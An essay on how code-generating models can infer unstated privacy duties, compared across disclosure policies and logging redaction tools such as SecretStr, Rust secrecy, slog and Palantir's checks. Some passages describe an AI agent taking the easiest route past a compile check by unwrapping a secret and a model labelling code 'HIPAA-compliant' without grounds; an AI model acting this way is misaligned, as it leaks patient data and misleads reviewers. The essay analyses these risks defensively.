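The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain what a model can infer from the word `diagnosis`. She set it out in a 2004 article and in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that no information is private or public in itself, and that people judge each flow of information from one party to another by the norms of its setting. Maria Keller can tell her oncologist about her illness without breaking any norm, but if the oncologist passes the same information to Maria's employer, that flow breaks the norms of medicine.

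Nissenbaum describes a flow by five things, and the code reveals only some of them:

| Part of the flow | In the clinic's log line | What the code shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | Maria Keller | The class name `Patient` |
| What kind of information it is | Her diagnosis | The field name `diagnosis` |
| Who sends it | The clinic | Perhaps a file name or a comment |
| Who receives it | Administrators and a monitoring company | Nothing |
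| On what terms it passes | She told her doctor in confidence | Nothing directly, but medicine has well-known norms |

A domain cue is evidence of a setting and the norms that come with it, but not of who will read the log.

A field name is stronger evidence that a program holds real patients' data if other programs rarely use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 2,000 programs hold such data and that 40 of those have a field named `diagnosis`. Suppose 19 of the other 1,900 also have one, because garages diagnose cars and network software diagnoses faults. A model that sees only the field name should then put the chance of real patients' data at 40 in 59, or about 68 per cent. A class named `Patient` raises that chance, while a neighbouring field named `species` lowers it a good deal, because the patients are probably animals.

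Even if a model correctly guesses the setting, it can't tell which law applies, because nothing in the booking function shows whether the clinic is in Dublin, under GDPR, or in Chicago, under HIPAA. This hardly matters for the log line, since medical confidentiality is older than both laws and both lead to the same code. It matters a lot if the developer asks for a function that schedules breach notifications, because the two laws set very different deadlines. A model can reasonably infer from a field name that it should withhold a value, but it can't infer a statutory deadline that way and should ask the developer.

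### What the developer would have agreed to

Few developers would say yes if asked whether the log should record every patient's diagnosis. Most of those who write code that does this have overlooked the question rather than decided it.

But when a model assumes the developer would agree, she hasn't made a decision, and the law makes the clinic responsible for building in data protection by default. After a year of generated code that quietly leaves out diagnoses, she knows no more about who reads the logs than she did at the start. She may then write the next log call herself and include the whole patient object. The clinic also couldn't tell a regulator how it decided what to log, because nobody there made that decision.

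This is a serious objection to protecting data without telling the developer, but a weak one to protecting it at all, because logging the whole patient object is also a decision about what the log will contain. A developer who doesn't know there is a decision to make doesn't get to make it just because the model wrote code that leaks the data. The model can leave the decision to her by including a sentence that tells her about it.

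### Which mistake is easier to undo

Once a log collector has sent a patient's diagnosis to a monitoring company, the clinic can ask for the copies back but can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has read them. Leaving a needed field out of the log seems much easier to fix, because the developer can add it to the log call and wait for the next failure.

The trouble with redaction is that it can't be undone for past events. If the program logs only "registration failed" when the database rejects Maria's record, developers can change the code to log more detail about future failures, but they can't recover the details left out of that log line.

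That is good enough for ordinary faults, because the ones worth fixing tend to recur, but not for a log kept as evidence. If an employee at a clinic read a neighbour's file last March and the log didn't record whose file it was, later log entries won't identify the patient.

### Whether the model notices, and what it then claims

The claim that models identify the duty reliably is the weakest of the four, because they rarely withheld the right data in tests that left the policy unstated. In a small study of ordinary requirements, *DevIntent and the Implicit Intent Violation Problem* (2026), Haing, Vidra and Setty deleted requirements from programming tasks and kept the tests for them hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a 94.3 per cent pass rate on the tests for stated requirements but violated the unstated intent on 54.5 per cent of the problems. When the researchers compared five solutions per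 problem, either all five met the hidden requirement or all five missed it on about 96 per cent of the qualifying problems.

The deleted requirements were things like returning a list in sorted order, and the pilot had only 49 problems, so the percentages don't carry over to privacy. If the pattern does carry over, a developer gains little by generating the booking function five times and comparing the versions, because either all five would log the diagnosis or none would.

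Unreliable protection can be worse than none if people trust it. Suppose a reviewer at the clinic catches 60 of every 100 leaks but skips any file labeled "HIPAA-compliant" in its opening comment. Without the model, 40 leaks get through. If the model prevents half of the 100 but adds that comment to every file, the other 50 get through because the reviewer skips them.

The harm here comes from the comment claiming compliance, which the model should not write. Compliance depends on contracts, access lists and staff training, none of which are in the file. The model should instead make narrower claims that a reviewer can check in a minute, such as "The log contains the booking number and no other patient data," and leave the clinic's lawyers to decide whether the system is compliant.

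With those repairs, the argument supports only a more modest conclusion, that a model should keep clearly sensitive values out of outputs that clearly don't need them and tell the developer what it withheld. In less clear cases, the right choice depends on how much harm the mistakes would do.

### Four policies and their costs

When a code model infers that an unstated privacy obligation may apply, it can follow only the stated request, protect the data silently, protect it and say so, or ask the user first.

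Following only the request is less neutral than it sounds, because in practice it means adding whatever programmers usually add, including their usual mistakes. The clinic's developer asked only for a booking and a reminder, but the model also wrote a log line and an analytics event, which caused two of the four leaks. A strictly literal model would have written neither.

The following example compares the policies in minutes of the clinic's working time. Every number is invented.

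- If a duty applies and the code ignores it, the resulting leak costs 1,000 minutes.
- If no duty applies and the model removed data anyway, the gap costs 120 minutes when the developer discovers it only on needing the data, and 10 minutes when she knew about it from a note.
- A note costs 1 minute, and the developer takes it in four times out of five.
- A question costs 15 minutes, mostly from the interruption, and she answers it correctly.

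With p as the probability that a duty applies, the expected costs are:

```
follow the request:    1000 p
protect silently:      120 (1 − p)
protect and say so:    1 + (1 − p)(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 120)  =  1 + 32 (1 − p)
ask first:             15
```

Each policy is cheapest somewhere:

| Program | p | Follow | Protect silently | Protect and say so | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs the temperature of a server room | 0.01 | **10** | 118.8 | 32.7 | 15 |
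| Logs a free-text field, with few other cues | 0.5 | 500 | 60 | 17 | **15** |
| Books appointments at a clinic | 0.9 | 900 | 12 | **4.2** | 15 |
| Handles the password from a login form | 0.995 | 995 | **0.6** | 1.2 | 15 |

Following the request as written is best only when p is below 1.5 per cent. Asking is best from there to about 56 per cent, and protecting the data with a note is best from there to nearly 99 per cent. Above that, silent protection is best, but it saves at most the one minute it takes to read the note. The note tells the developer what her program does, so there is little reason to leave it out, even for passwords.

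The 1,000 minutes don't include the harm the leak does to Maria, who has no say in the choice. Counting that harm would narrow the range in which a model should simply follow the request.

Asking looks good in this example partly because a developer is there to answer. A coding agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for a reply. If a question takes 120 minutes, asking is never the best option, and protecting with a note becomes the best from about 3 per cent upwards. The answer may also be wrong, since a developer who has forgotten about the monitoring company will say that only her own team reads the logs.

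Asking is the better choice when the removed data can't be recovered. Suppose a wrongly removed value loses the developer 2,000 minutes if they don't notice in time. At p = 0.9, protecting with a note then loses 41.8 minutes on average, because one developer in five misses the note, and asking is again the option that loses the least time.

The note can be one sentence: "I logged the booking number instead of the patient record; change the `log.info` call if you need more." J. Wu's AssumptionMiner (2026), also described in the article on DevIntent, generates such notes systematically by listing the assumptions behind a piece of generated code. When the developer corrects an assumption, it rewrites only the parts that depend on it. On 180 ambiguous tasks with 676 labelled assumptions, it reached an F1 score of 0.816, where 1 would mean that it listed every assumption and nothing else. That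 is good enough to be useful, but if the line about the log is the fourteenth of twenty, fewer than four in five developers will take it in.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two companies that make code models publish documents on how the models should behave, and both cover expectations that a user hasn't stated. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to consider "plausible implicit goals and preferences of stakeholders". Stakeholders include third parties, which seems to cover Maria. But the model must "never overstep" by pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor logically dictate. When the model can't tell what the user intends, it should give a robust answer or "a safe guess", state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate.

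This wording comes from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI has revised the document twice since, most recently on 18 August 2026. The changes summarised in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities. The summaries also list some small edits, but no change to this passage.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, uses the term "background desiderata" for standards that a response should meet "even if not explicitly stated", such as keeping code in the same programming language. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, Anthropic wants it to "point out (but not necessarily fix)" them.

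It may help to distinguish between new and existing code. When the model writes a patient booking function from scratch, it chooses what to log, and it can leave out the diagnosis without changing anything the developer asked for. When it edits a file in which a colleague already logs the whole patient object, the log call may serve a purpose that the model can't see, so it should report the leak and leave the line unchanged until someone answers.

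The companies differ more in how far they trust the model's judgement. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, though it accepts that rules make most sense where errors are serious enough for predictability to become critical. Lawyers would call this a preference for standards, and an article excerpted in Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes Claude's constitution that way. Data protection laws also tend to set standards, such as "limited to what is necessary", and somebody has to decide what they mean for a particular log line.

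OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company prefers explicit rules. A model has only the current interaction to go on and rarely has information about the "downstream use, or what safeguards exist outside the model". The booking function doesn't show these parts of the flow. A more intelligent model would detect more cues, but it still wouldn't have access to the monitoring company's contract. OpenAI also argues that intelligence doesn't settle value judgements, and that ambiguity does more harm as models grow more capable and more widely used. It concedes that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters.

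### The case for written rules

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) go much further in arguing for explicit rules in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely and securely. In 49, the agent received no rules about security or safety. Another 19 gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven stated requirements that someone could check against the agent's actions.

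Privacy benchmarks without stated rules rely on common sense, and their designers disagree about what that is. One benchmark requires an agent always to ask permission before sharing private information, while another requires it to judge whether the social setting is suitable. In a benchmark for customer-management software, one task counts a question about a sales lead as a privacy violation, and another requires an answer to nearly the same question. If researchers who design privacy tests can't keep their unstated norms consistent, a model that infers such norms from thousands of public projects is unlikely to do better.

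Hong and colleagues also dispute that acting on implicit intent is always safer. One of the benchmarks treats an agent as unsafe if it follows instructions too rigidly and misses what the user meant. They argue that following the explicit instruction may be preferable when updating medical records. That seems right for the content of a record. If a doctor dictates an unusual dose, the software should not silently replace it with the usual one. The argument is less persuasive for a log line when there is no explicit instruction about its content.

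Their main evidence comes from 126 requirements they collected for an airline and retail assistant, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of these, 88 with simple checks. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Stronger models did better, but not well enough. On one benchmark, 52 per cent of runs with GPT-4o had violations, compared with 20 per cent with GPT-5.

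All of this is about what agents do while they work, such as cancelling a flight that has already left. The clinic's leak happens later, when the generated program runs. The researchers set aside the requirement "No PII should be stored persistently" (PII is personally identifiable information) because an agent can't fulfil it through its own behaviour. But it is a normal requirement for generated code, which either meets it or doesn't. The share of 93 in 126 is therefore weak evidence of how many privacy rules for generated programs a machine could enforce.

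The argument for stating the rules carries over better to code models. Every benchmark with rules that applied across its tasks was for an agent with a narrow job, because only then could someone list the rules in advance. A code model can be asked for any kind of software, and nobody can list the rules for every program it might write. But the clinic's booking system is narrow, and four lines of instructions cover most of its leaks.

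If the clinic has written those lines, the model should follow them without guessing. The argument for inference concerns a clinic that has written none, and telling that clinic to write better requirements doesn't protect its patients today. When the model first sees `Patient` in such a project, it can propose a rule for the instruction file, such as "Logs identify patients by booking number only," rather than rely on a guess. The developer only has to accept or change the rule once, and it then covers every later log call. The rule also records that somebody at the clinic made the decision.

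### Five hard cases

Suppose a hospital asks for a log of who opens which patient's file. Like the clinic's audit log under HIPAA, it needs the patient's number in every line. A model that has learned the rule "no patient identifiers in logs" might replace the number with `[redacted]`. The log would then show that a nurse opened 40 files on Sunday but not whose, so nobody could use it to find out whether she was reading about her neighbours. Contextual integrity gives a better answer here than a list of forbidden fields. The log's purpose is to identify the patient to the staff who investigate misuse. They don't need the patient's diagnosis, so the model should keep the number and leave out the rest of the patient's record. If it can't tell whether a log serves this purpose, it should ask, since nobody can restore the missing identities later.

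A prototype with invented data raises the opposite problem. If the developer says that Maria Keller doesn't exist and the program is for a demonstration on Thursday, no duty applies, and the developer won't want consent screens or an encryption scheme. The booking function should still log the booking number instead of the patient, because this takes no more code, and prototypes often end up with real users while the original log calls are still in place. The model should choose the safe version wherever it takes no extra work, skip the protections that do require extra work, and mention in a sentence what the program would need before real patients use it.

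The developer tracing a live fault has a stronger claim to the data. Registrations are failing, patients are waiting at the desk, and she asks the model to log the records that the database rejects. A question about data protection is unwelcome at this point. The model can give her something narrower that will often do:

```python
empty = [field for field, value in vars(patient).items() if value is None]
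log.error("Registration failed, empty fields: %s", empty)
```

For Maria's failed registration this would print `['device']`, which fully explains the failure. That output wouldn't help if an unusual character in a name were the cause. The model should therefore list what it left out and show how to log one more field if she needs it. If she needs the complete record, a temporary file that only she can open is better than the shared log, provided someone deletes it afterwards.

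A model can infer almost nothing about a field's contents from the name `notes`. At a bicycle shop, the field might hold "rear brake squeaks". At a clinic, it might hold "prefers mornings" or "HIV positive, husband doesn't know", and nobody can tell which until the program runs. The model has to judge from the surrounding code. Inside a `Patient` class, it should treat `notes` like a diagnosis and say so. In a `Customer` class with no other cues, the odds that the field is sensitive may be closer to even, and the model can ask once what staff write there and apply the answer to the whole project. If nobody is available to answer, leaving free text out of the log is the better guess, because developers seldom need it to explain a fault.

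The last case is a developer who writes "log everything". She has given an instruction, so the model can no longer rely on what she would have said, but "everything" could mean every event or every field. The sensible first version logs every booking, change and failure by number, and the model explains that it read the request this way because logging complete records would put diagnoses in the log.

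The developer may reply that she does want the complete records. OpenAI wants its models to push back politely in such cases and then respect the user's decision. Anthropic tells Claude to follow unusual instructions from the businesses that deploy it if there is plausibly a legitimate reason, and to give them less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. The clinic could plausibly have such a reason, since the log might be kept for two days on a server that only the treating doctors can open. The model can't verify that, and the developer can't consent on Maria's behalf. But the clinic is responsible for the decision and knows more about its servers than the model does, so the model should warn the developer once and then write what she asked for.

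Passwords are different, because she would hardly ever need a readable password to explain a fault. The model should leave them out even then, and tell her that it has. If it didn't tell her, she would think the log was complete until she needed it.

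## Wrapper types and redacting loggers

A code model can leave the diagnosis out of a log line and tell the developer why, but a colleague can still add an unsafe line a week later. A wrapper type gives longer-lasting protection because it holds the sensitive value and hides it unless the code explicitly extracts it. Once the developer declares `diagnosis` with such a type, this protection covers every line that tries to print the field, including lines written by people and models that were never told to keep it out of the logs.

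Someone still has to decide that diagnoses are sensitive, but only once, in the class definition, rather than in each log call.

### The booking function with SecretStr

Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types, has a wrapper type called `SecretStr`. Pydantic's *Types/secrets* describes it as a type for sensitive information that should not be visible "in logging or tracebacks". In this version of the clinic's code, the classes use `SecretStr` and the function keeps all its careless lines:

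```python
from pydantic import BaseModel, SecretStr

class Patient(BaseModel):
    number: str
    name: SecretStr
    email: SecretStr
    diagnosis: SecretStr
    device: SecretStr

class Slot(BaseModel):
    start: datetime
    department: SecretStr

def book(patient, slot, db, push, analytics):
    log.info("Booking %s for %s", slot.start, patient)
    try:
        booking_id = db.add_booking(patient, slot)
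    except Exception as exc:
        return {"ok": False, "error": str(exc)}
    push.schedule(patient.device.get_secret_value(),
                  at=slot.start - timedelta(days=1),
                  text=f"{slot.department} appointment tomorrow at {slot.start:%H:%M}")
    analytics.track("appointment_booked", {"email": patient.email})
    return {"ok": True, "booking_id": booking_id}
```

The only change inside `book` is the call to `get_secret_value()`, which returns the real push token. The push service needs it to reach Maria Keller's phone. The log line now looks like this:

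```
Booking 2026-11-03 09:30:00 for number='P-20417' name=SecretStr('**********')
email=SecretStr('**********') diagnosis=SecretStr('**********')
device=SecretStr('**********')
```

The other three leaking lines change less neatly:

| Line | Before | With `SecretStr` |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | "Oncology appointment tomorrow at 09:30" | "********** appointment tomorrow at 09:30" |
| Analytics event | Maria's email address | Ten asterisks or a crash, depending on how the analytics library converts the event to text |
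| Returned error | The database's error text | The same text, including any values that `add_booking` unwrapped for its query |

The analytics call may crash because Python's standard `json` module raises an error when it tries to convert a `SecretStr`. The reminder no longer discloses the department, but it shows asterisks instead, and no clinic would want to send that. The developer can now see that both lines are wrong and has to rewrite them. She gets no such warning from the returned error, because the database needs the real values and `add_booking` has to pass them unmasked.

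The wrapper also helps where there is no log call. Django's error reports include the text form of local variables, so a report on a crash in `book` would show the patient with four masked fields. But if `add_booking` has copied the diagnosis into an ordinary variable, the report shows the diagnosis in full.

Masking at run time can break a feature without anyone noticing. Once `patient.name` is masked, an email greeting written as `f"Dear {patient.name}"` reads "Dear **********" instead of "Dear Maria". The program doesn't crash, and a functional test that checks only whether the email was sent will pass.

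### How wrapped values still get out

`get_secret_value()` returns an ordinary string, and Python keeps no record of where it came from:

```python
diagnosis = patient.diagnosis.get_secret_value()
letter = f"Referral for {diagnosis}"
log.info("Sending: %s", letter)      # Sending: Referral for breast cancer
```

Unwrapping the value may be legitimate, since a referral letter has to name the illness. The leak happens two lines later, where the value no longer looks secret.

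A value can also get out before the program wraps it. The request logger that records the whole form still does so, because the form arrives as plain text. Pydantic's own error messages can have the same effect. If Maria registers without a device, the program can't build a `Patient` object, and the resulting error quotes the input:

```
1 validation error for Patient
device
  Field required [type=missing, input_value={'number': 'P-20417',
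  'na...nosis': 'breast cancer'}, input_type=dict]
```

Pydantic shortens long input in its error messages by cutting out the middle, which in this case leaves the diagnosis visible. The `hide_input_in_errors` setting removes the input from the message, but the developer has to know she needs it.

Converting an object to JSON is another weak point. By default, Pydantic writes asterisks there too. That is useless if the clinic has to send the record to a laboratory, so the documentation shows how to add a serialiser, a small function that writes the real value:

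```python
@field_serializer('diagnosis', when_used='json')
def dump_secret(self, v):
    return v.get_secret_value()
```

After this change, converting a patient to JSON always includes the diagnosis. A colleague who logs `patient.model_dump_json()` has no reason to expect that, because `print(patient)` still shows asterisks.

Data derived from a secret has no wrapper unless the developer adds one. If the code unwraps the diagnosis to set `priority = "high"` for cancer patients, `priority` is an ordinary string. The mask also reveals whether a field is empty, because Pydantic prints an empty `SecretStr` as an empty string and any other value as asterisks. In a field for HIV medication, asterisks would mean that the patient takes some.

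A wrapper protects only the fields it is applied to. A patient can type "only mornings, because of my chemo" into a preferred-times field, and if nobody thought to wrap that field, the text can still reach the logs.

### Secrets that do not compile

`SecretStr` lets careless code run and hides the value. In the programming language Rust, the secrecy library can stop such code from running at all. Rust prints a value with the placeholder `{}` only if its type defines an ordinary text form, and secrecy deliberately gives its wrapper none:

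```rust
log::info!("Booked: {}", patient.diagnosis);                   // does not compile
log::info!("Booked: {:?}", patient.diagnosis);                 // SecretBox<str>([REDACTED])
log::info!("Booked: {}", patient.diagnosis.expose_secret());   // breast cancer
```

The second placeholder, `{:?}`, prints a value in its debugging format. The wrapper has such a format, which prints a mask, so that line compiles. The compiler therefore rejects only some careless printing, and masking at run time covers the rest.

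The advantage of a compile-time error over a mask is that the developer learns of the problem before anyone uses the program, even if the problem is in code that no test runs, such as the handler for a rare database error. "Dear {}" with a wrapped name would not compile either, so no patient would get a letter with asterisks in place of their name.

*Crate secrecy* on docs.rs lists making access to secrets "explicit and easy-to-audit" among the library's goals. Code that converts a wrapped value to JSON does not compile unless the programmer has opted in for that type, whereas Pydantic would write asterisks in place of the value. The wrapper also erases the value from memory when the program is done with it.

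Secrets are less well protected while a program is reading them in. The documentation for iqlusion's Rust library, *secrecy 0.10.3*, warns programmers to clean up the unparsed input themselves. It promises protection only "as much as possible", because the code that reads the data may make its own copies. A Rust program that logs the raw booking form exposes the same data as a Python program that does.

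Wrappers that are easier to use protect less. vaultly's *Security model* describes a small Python library that masks a whole settings object but leaves each value inside it as an ordinary string, so database drivers can use the values without unwrapping them. Printing `config` hides the password, but printing `config.db_password` shows it. For the clinic, this design would fix the original log line but not one that logs only `patient.diagnosis`.

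### What Go, Apple, .NET and Palantir offer

Some programming languages and platforms build similar protection into their logging. They differ most in how they treat a value that nobody has marked.

Go's standard logging package, slog, lets a type define how it appears in logs. According to Go's *Package slog*, a type does this with a method called `LogValue`, and one suggested use is redacting passwords. In Go (2022), the example is a token that always logs as `REDACTED_TOKEN`. The clinic could use the method to list the fields that may appear:

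```go
func (p Patient) LogValue() slog.Value {
    return slog.GroupValue(slog.String("number", p.Number))
}
```

A log call that receives a patient now records only the number. If a colleague later adds a field for allergies, the field stays out of the log until someone lists it. Arcjet's *How do you redact sensitive data from Go logs?* gives this as the main argument for the style. But slog uses the method only for values it receives directly. In an example on DEV Community, a program logs a record containing a protected token, and the log line includes `Token:ThisIsSecretToken`. Similarly, logging a `Booking` that contains a `Patient` would print every field of the patient, and so would Go's ordinary print function.

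Apple's logging system hides strings by default. Apple's *Generating Log Messages from Your Code* explains that the system redacts strings and complex objects whose content the program supplies at run time, but shows integers, decimal numbers and true-or-false values. Suppose the clinic's iPhone app contains this line:

```swift
logger.info("\(patient.name), \(patient.age), HIV positive: \(patient.hivPositive)")
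```

The log would read "&lt;private&gt;, 54, HIV positive: true". The system hides the name but shows the test result because it redacts by data type rather than meaning. The developer can hide the result too by adding `privacy: .private`, an option in Apple's *OSLogPrivacy*, to the last value. She may not notice that this is necessary, because when she runs the program from Xcode, Apple's development tool, even strings appear unredacted. An Apple engineer confirms in Apple Developer Forums' *Logging not redacting strings in Xcode* that this is expected.

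Hiding strings by default also removes useful information from logs. steipete.me's *Logging privacy shenanigans* describes a developer who expects to see which user connected to which session but gets "User &lt;private&gt; connected to session &lt;private&gt;". The quickest fix is to mark both values public. Apple offers a better option, which replaces each value with a hash, so a developer can see that two lines concern the same account without learning which account it is. In *Recording Private Data in the System Log*, Quinn, the engineer who confirmed the Xcode behaviour, accepts that recording private data sometimes makes sense. The anonymity network Tor has a Rust library, documented in docs.rs' *Crate safelog*, with a guard that can turn safe logging on or off. This would suit a developer who is tracing a live fault, but she would have to remember to turn safe logging back on afterwards.

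In .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, the developer labels data by kind and then assigns each label a redactor, a function that erases or replaces the value. Microsoft's *Data classification in .NET* also describes labels for data with no classification and for data whose classification is unknown. Microsoft's *Data redaction* says that .NET erases the value if a label has no redactor of its own. This default is safe for labelled data but does not protect data the developer hasn't labelled.

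The .NET 8 redaction system has several parts, and omitting one can disable it. In *Redacting sensitive data in logs with Microsoft.Extensions.Compliance.Redaction*, Lock labelled his data and enabled redaction in the logger but forgot to register the redaction service, so the default redactor did nothing and the log showed every value unredacted. He then registered a redactor without listing the labels it was for, and .NET applied it to none. He also found that ordinary calls such as `logger.Debug()` bypass redaction, and that a labelled property loses its protection when the code passes it to a log method as a plain parameter. Microsoft's example avoids the last problem by labelling the parameter itself.

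One of the redactors replaces each value with a keyed hash. Without the key, nobody can identify a value by hashing guesses, as was possible with BetterHelp's hashed email addresses. But equal values still produce equal hashes. An administrator who knows that Maria has breast cancer could look up the hash in her log line and use it to find every other patient with the same illness.

The American data-analysis company Palantir requires a decision in every log call. With the library in Palantir's *Safe-Logging* (2017), a Java programmer would write:

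```java
log.info("Stored booking",
         SafeArg.of("booking", bookingId),
         UnsafeArg.of("diagnosis", patient.getDiagnosis()));
```

`UnsafeArg` only labels the diagnosis so that a later stage, such as the log collector, can drop it. Programmers could easily forget the labels, so Palantir's *baseline-error-prone* adds checks to the Java compiler. The first requires the message to be fixed text, so that nobody can build a patient's name into it. The second accepts only labelled values as parameters. Another prevents programmers from declaring certain names safe, and the clinic could add `diagnosis` to those names. Palantir's logging library for Rust also requires a fixed message, so the message "can always be considered safe", according to docs.rs.

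Palantir's approach is also the only one of these that handles error messages from other people's code. When it collects logs, it redacts the text of all exceptions except those a programmer has built from declared parts. This would remove the quoted database row with Maria's diagnosis. It would also remove the explanations of many harmless faults, so one of the checks prompts programmers to use exceptions built from declared parts.

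A programmer can switch the checks off for one line with an annotation. A developer reports in a GitHub issue having to do this because a helper function returned its parameters in a form the checks did not recognise. The checks also produce only warnings unless the project tells the compiler to treat warnings as errors.

### Three kinds of redacting logger

A redacting logger removes or masks sensitive values before the program writes them to the log. Unlike a wrapper type, it needs no changes to the classes or the log calls, so the clinic can add one to an old program in an afternoon. It protects only the log, because the reminder and the analytics event don't pass through it.

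Redacting loggers choose what to remove by patterns in the text, by a blocklist of forbidden field names, or by an allowlist of permitted ones. The following functions are minimal versions:

```python
import re

def by_pattern(event):
    pattern = r"[\w.]+@[\w.]+|\b\d{10}\b"      # email addresses, phone numbers
    return {k: re.sub(pattern, "***", v) for k, v in event.items()}

def by_blocklist(event):
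    blocked = ("name", "email", "diagnosis", "password")
    return {k: "***" if any(word in k for word in blocked) else v
            for k, v in event.items()}

def by_allowlist(event):
    allowed = {"event", "request", "error"}
    return {k: v if k in allowed else "***" for k, v in event.items()}
```

The table shows one log line, split into its fields, after each function has processed it:

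| Field | Original | Patterns | Blocklist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `event` | registration failed | registration failed | registration failed | registration failed |
| `request` | 4155550142 | *** | 4155550142 | 4155550142 |
| `hostname` | web-2 | web-2 | *** | *** |
| `email` | maria.keller@example.org | *** | *** | *** |
| `dx` | breast cancer | breast cancer | breast cancer | *** |
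| `error` | no device in row (P-20417, Maria Keller, breast cancer) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The pattern filter finds the email address but also wrongly matches the request number as a phone number, so the developer can't look up the failed request. It misses the diagnosis because an illness has no fixed format. Patterns also go out of date. In *fix*, Evrard-Nil (2026) repaired a filter for errors from vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers. The filter looked for `'input':`, but the errors used Pydantic's newer format, which has `input_value=` instead, so replies to malformed requests could include what users had written.

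The blocklist removes the server's name because "hostname" contains "name". Matching parts of words is still sensible, since an exact match for "name" would miss `patient_name`. But the blocklist misses `dx`, a common medical abbreviation for "diagnosis", because nobody added it. Such gaps would be more likely with a code model that makes up field names while writing the code.

Only the allowlist removes `dx`. It also removes the harmless server name, but that mistake is easy to notice and can be fixed by adding one word to the list. The row in `error` gets past all three functions. The allowlist permits that field because developers need to know what went wrong, and filtering by field name can't control what the database writes there. The clinic should log the type of error instead and take `error` off the list.

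Partial masks can leak data too. An example in *Log redaction*, a guide from the open-source log-collection project OpenTelemetry, keeps the first letter and the domain of an email address, so Maria's becomes `m***@example.org`. If she used `info@maria-keller.example`, the mask would hide most of `info` but leave her name visible in the domain. dature, a Python library for loading settings, can leave characters visible at both ends of a secret, and it shows the whole value if it is too short to mask. With two characters visible at each end, a four-digit PIN would appear in full.

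All three kinds work best when the log call passes its data as separate fields. If the developer writes `log.info(f"Booked {patient}")`, Python builds the message before the logger receives it, so the logger has no field names to check. GLAIR's *Safe Logger*, a Python logger with an allowlist, falls back on pattern matching for such text and calls this "best-effort". A wrapper type still works here because it masks the value while Python builds the message, so the two methods complement each other.

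The next table gives the narrow guarantee that each tool offers and its treatment of data that nobody marked or listed:

| Tool | Guarantee | Data nobody marked or listed |
|---|---|---|
| `SecretStr` | Printing the wrapper doesn't show its content | Printed |
| Rust's secrecy | The wrapper doesn't compile with `{}` and prints a mask with `{:?}` | Printed |
| Go's `LogValue` | A value passed directly to slog appears as its method defines | Printed |
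| Apple's logging | Run-time strings stay hidden unless the code makes them public, except in Xcode | Strings hidden, numbers printed |
| .NET redaction | Labelled data goes through its redactor if the log method supports redaction | Printed |
| Palantir's checks | Each logged value carries a label, if the project treats warnings as errors | Compiler error |
| Pattern filter | Text that matches a pattern doesn't reach the log | Printed |
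| Blocklist | Fields with listed names don't reach the log | Printed |
| Allowlist | Only listed fields reach the log | Hidden |

For a new program, the best combination seems to be wrapper types on the sensitive fields and an allowlist in the logger. For an old one, the allowlist alone is a reasonable start.

### Types that follow the information

A wrapper stops tracking a value once the code unwraps it, whereas an information-flow type system labels the value with who may read it and applies that label to everything the program computes from it.

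The best-known example is Jif, an extension of Java that grew out of a language called JFlow, which Andrew Myers published in 1999. A slightly simplified Jif program for the clinic might include these lines:

```java
String{Clinic->Doctor} diagnosis;               // the clinic lets doctors read this
boolean{Clinic->Doctor,Admin} urgent = false;   // administrators may read this too

if (diagnosis.equals("breast cancer")) {
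    urgent = true;                              // the compiler rejects this line
}
```

The compiler would reject `line = diagnosis` if administrators could read `line`. It also rejects `urgent = true`, which copies nothing from the diagnosis, because an administrator who sees that `urgent` is true could conclude that the patient has breast cancer. The compiler gives each statement a label for what someone could learn from knowing that it ran. Inside the `if`, that label is `{Clinic->Doctor}`, so the code there may not change anything that administrators can read.

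Jif covers the derived data that `SecretStr` and canary tests miss. Its type rules are meant to enforce noninterference except where the programmer explicitly declassifies data, which Jif allows only in code that has the clinic's authority. Jif doesn't cover everything an observer might measure, such as the program's running time.

Researchers have built substantial programs in Jif, including an electronic voting system called Civitas, but hardly any company uses it. The labels spread through a program. A function that receives a diagnosis needs labels on its parameters, its result and the errors it can raise, and so does each function it calls, including those in libraries written without Jif. Even an error that Java programmers normally ignore, such as a missing object, can disclose information when it occurs, so the code has to account for it. Many ordinary features also depend on secrets.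 The message "This slot is taken" needs a declassification, and someone would have to review each of the dozens in a clinic's program. A team would also have to use Jif's own compiler instead of the standard Java tools.

Code models might save some of this effort, because they could write the tedious labels and the compiler would check that the labels fit together, though not that they are right. If a model wrongly labels diagnoses as readable by administrators, the program still compiles and the log can contain diagnoses.

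### When a model writes the code

A coding agent that tries to log a wrapped diagnosis in Rust gets a compile error because the type has no ordinary text form. To make the code compile, the agent can remove the diagnosis from the log line or add `.expose_secret()`. Both versions pass the functional tests, and adding `.expose_secret()` is the smaller change.

The compiler therefore can't force a model to protect the data. It does make the leak visible. In the original booking function, the leak was the word `patient` at the end of an ordinary log call, and a reviewer had to know about `@dataclass` to understand it. With a wrapper, the same leak contains a call named `expose_secret` or `get_secret_value`. A reviewer can search for that name, and the clinic can forbid it outside a few files:

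```python
from pathlib import Path

AGREED = {"database.py", "reminders.py"}

def test_unwrapping_only_where_agreed():
    found = {p.name for p in Path("clinic").rglob("*.py")
             if "get_secret_value" in p.read_text()}
    assert found <= AGREED
```

This test fails if a person or a model unwraps a value anywhere else. An agent that runs the tests has to fix the failure before it finishes, so the previously unstated rule about the log now affects whether its work succeeds.

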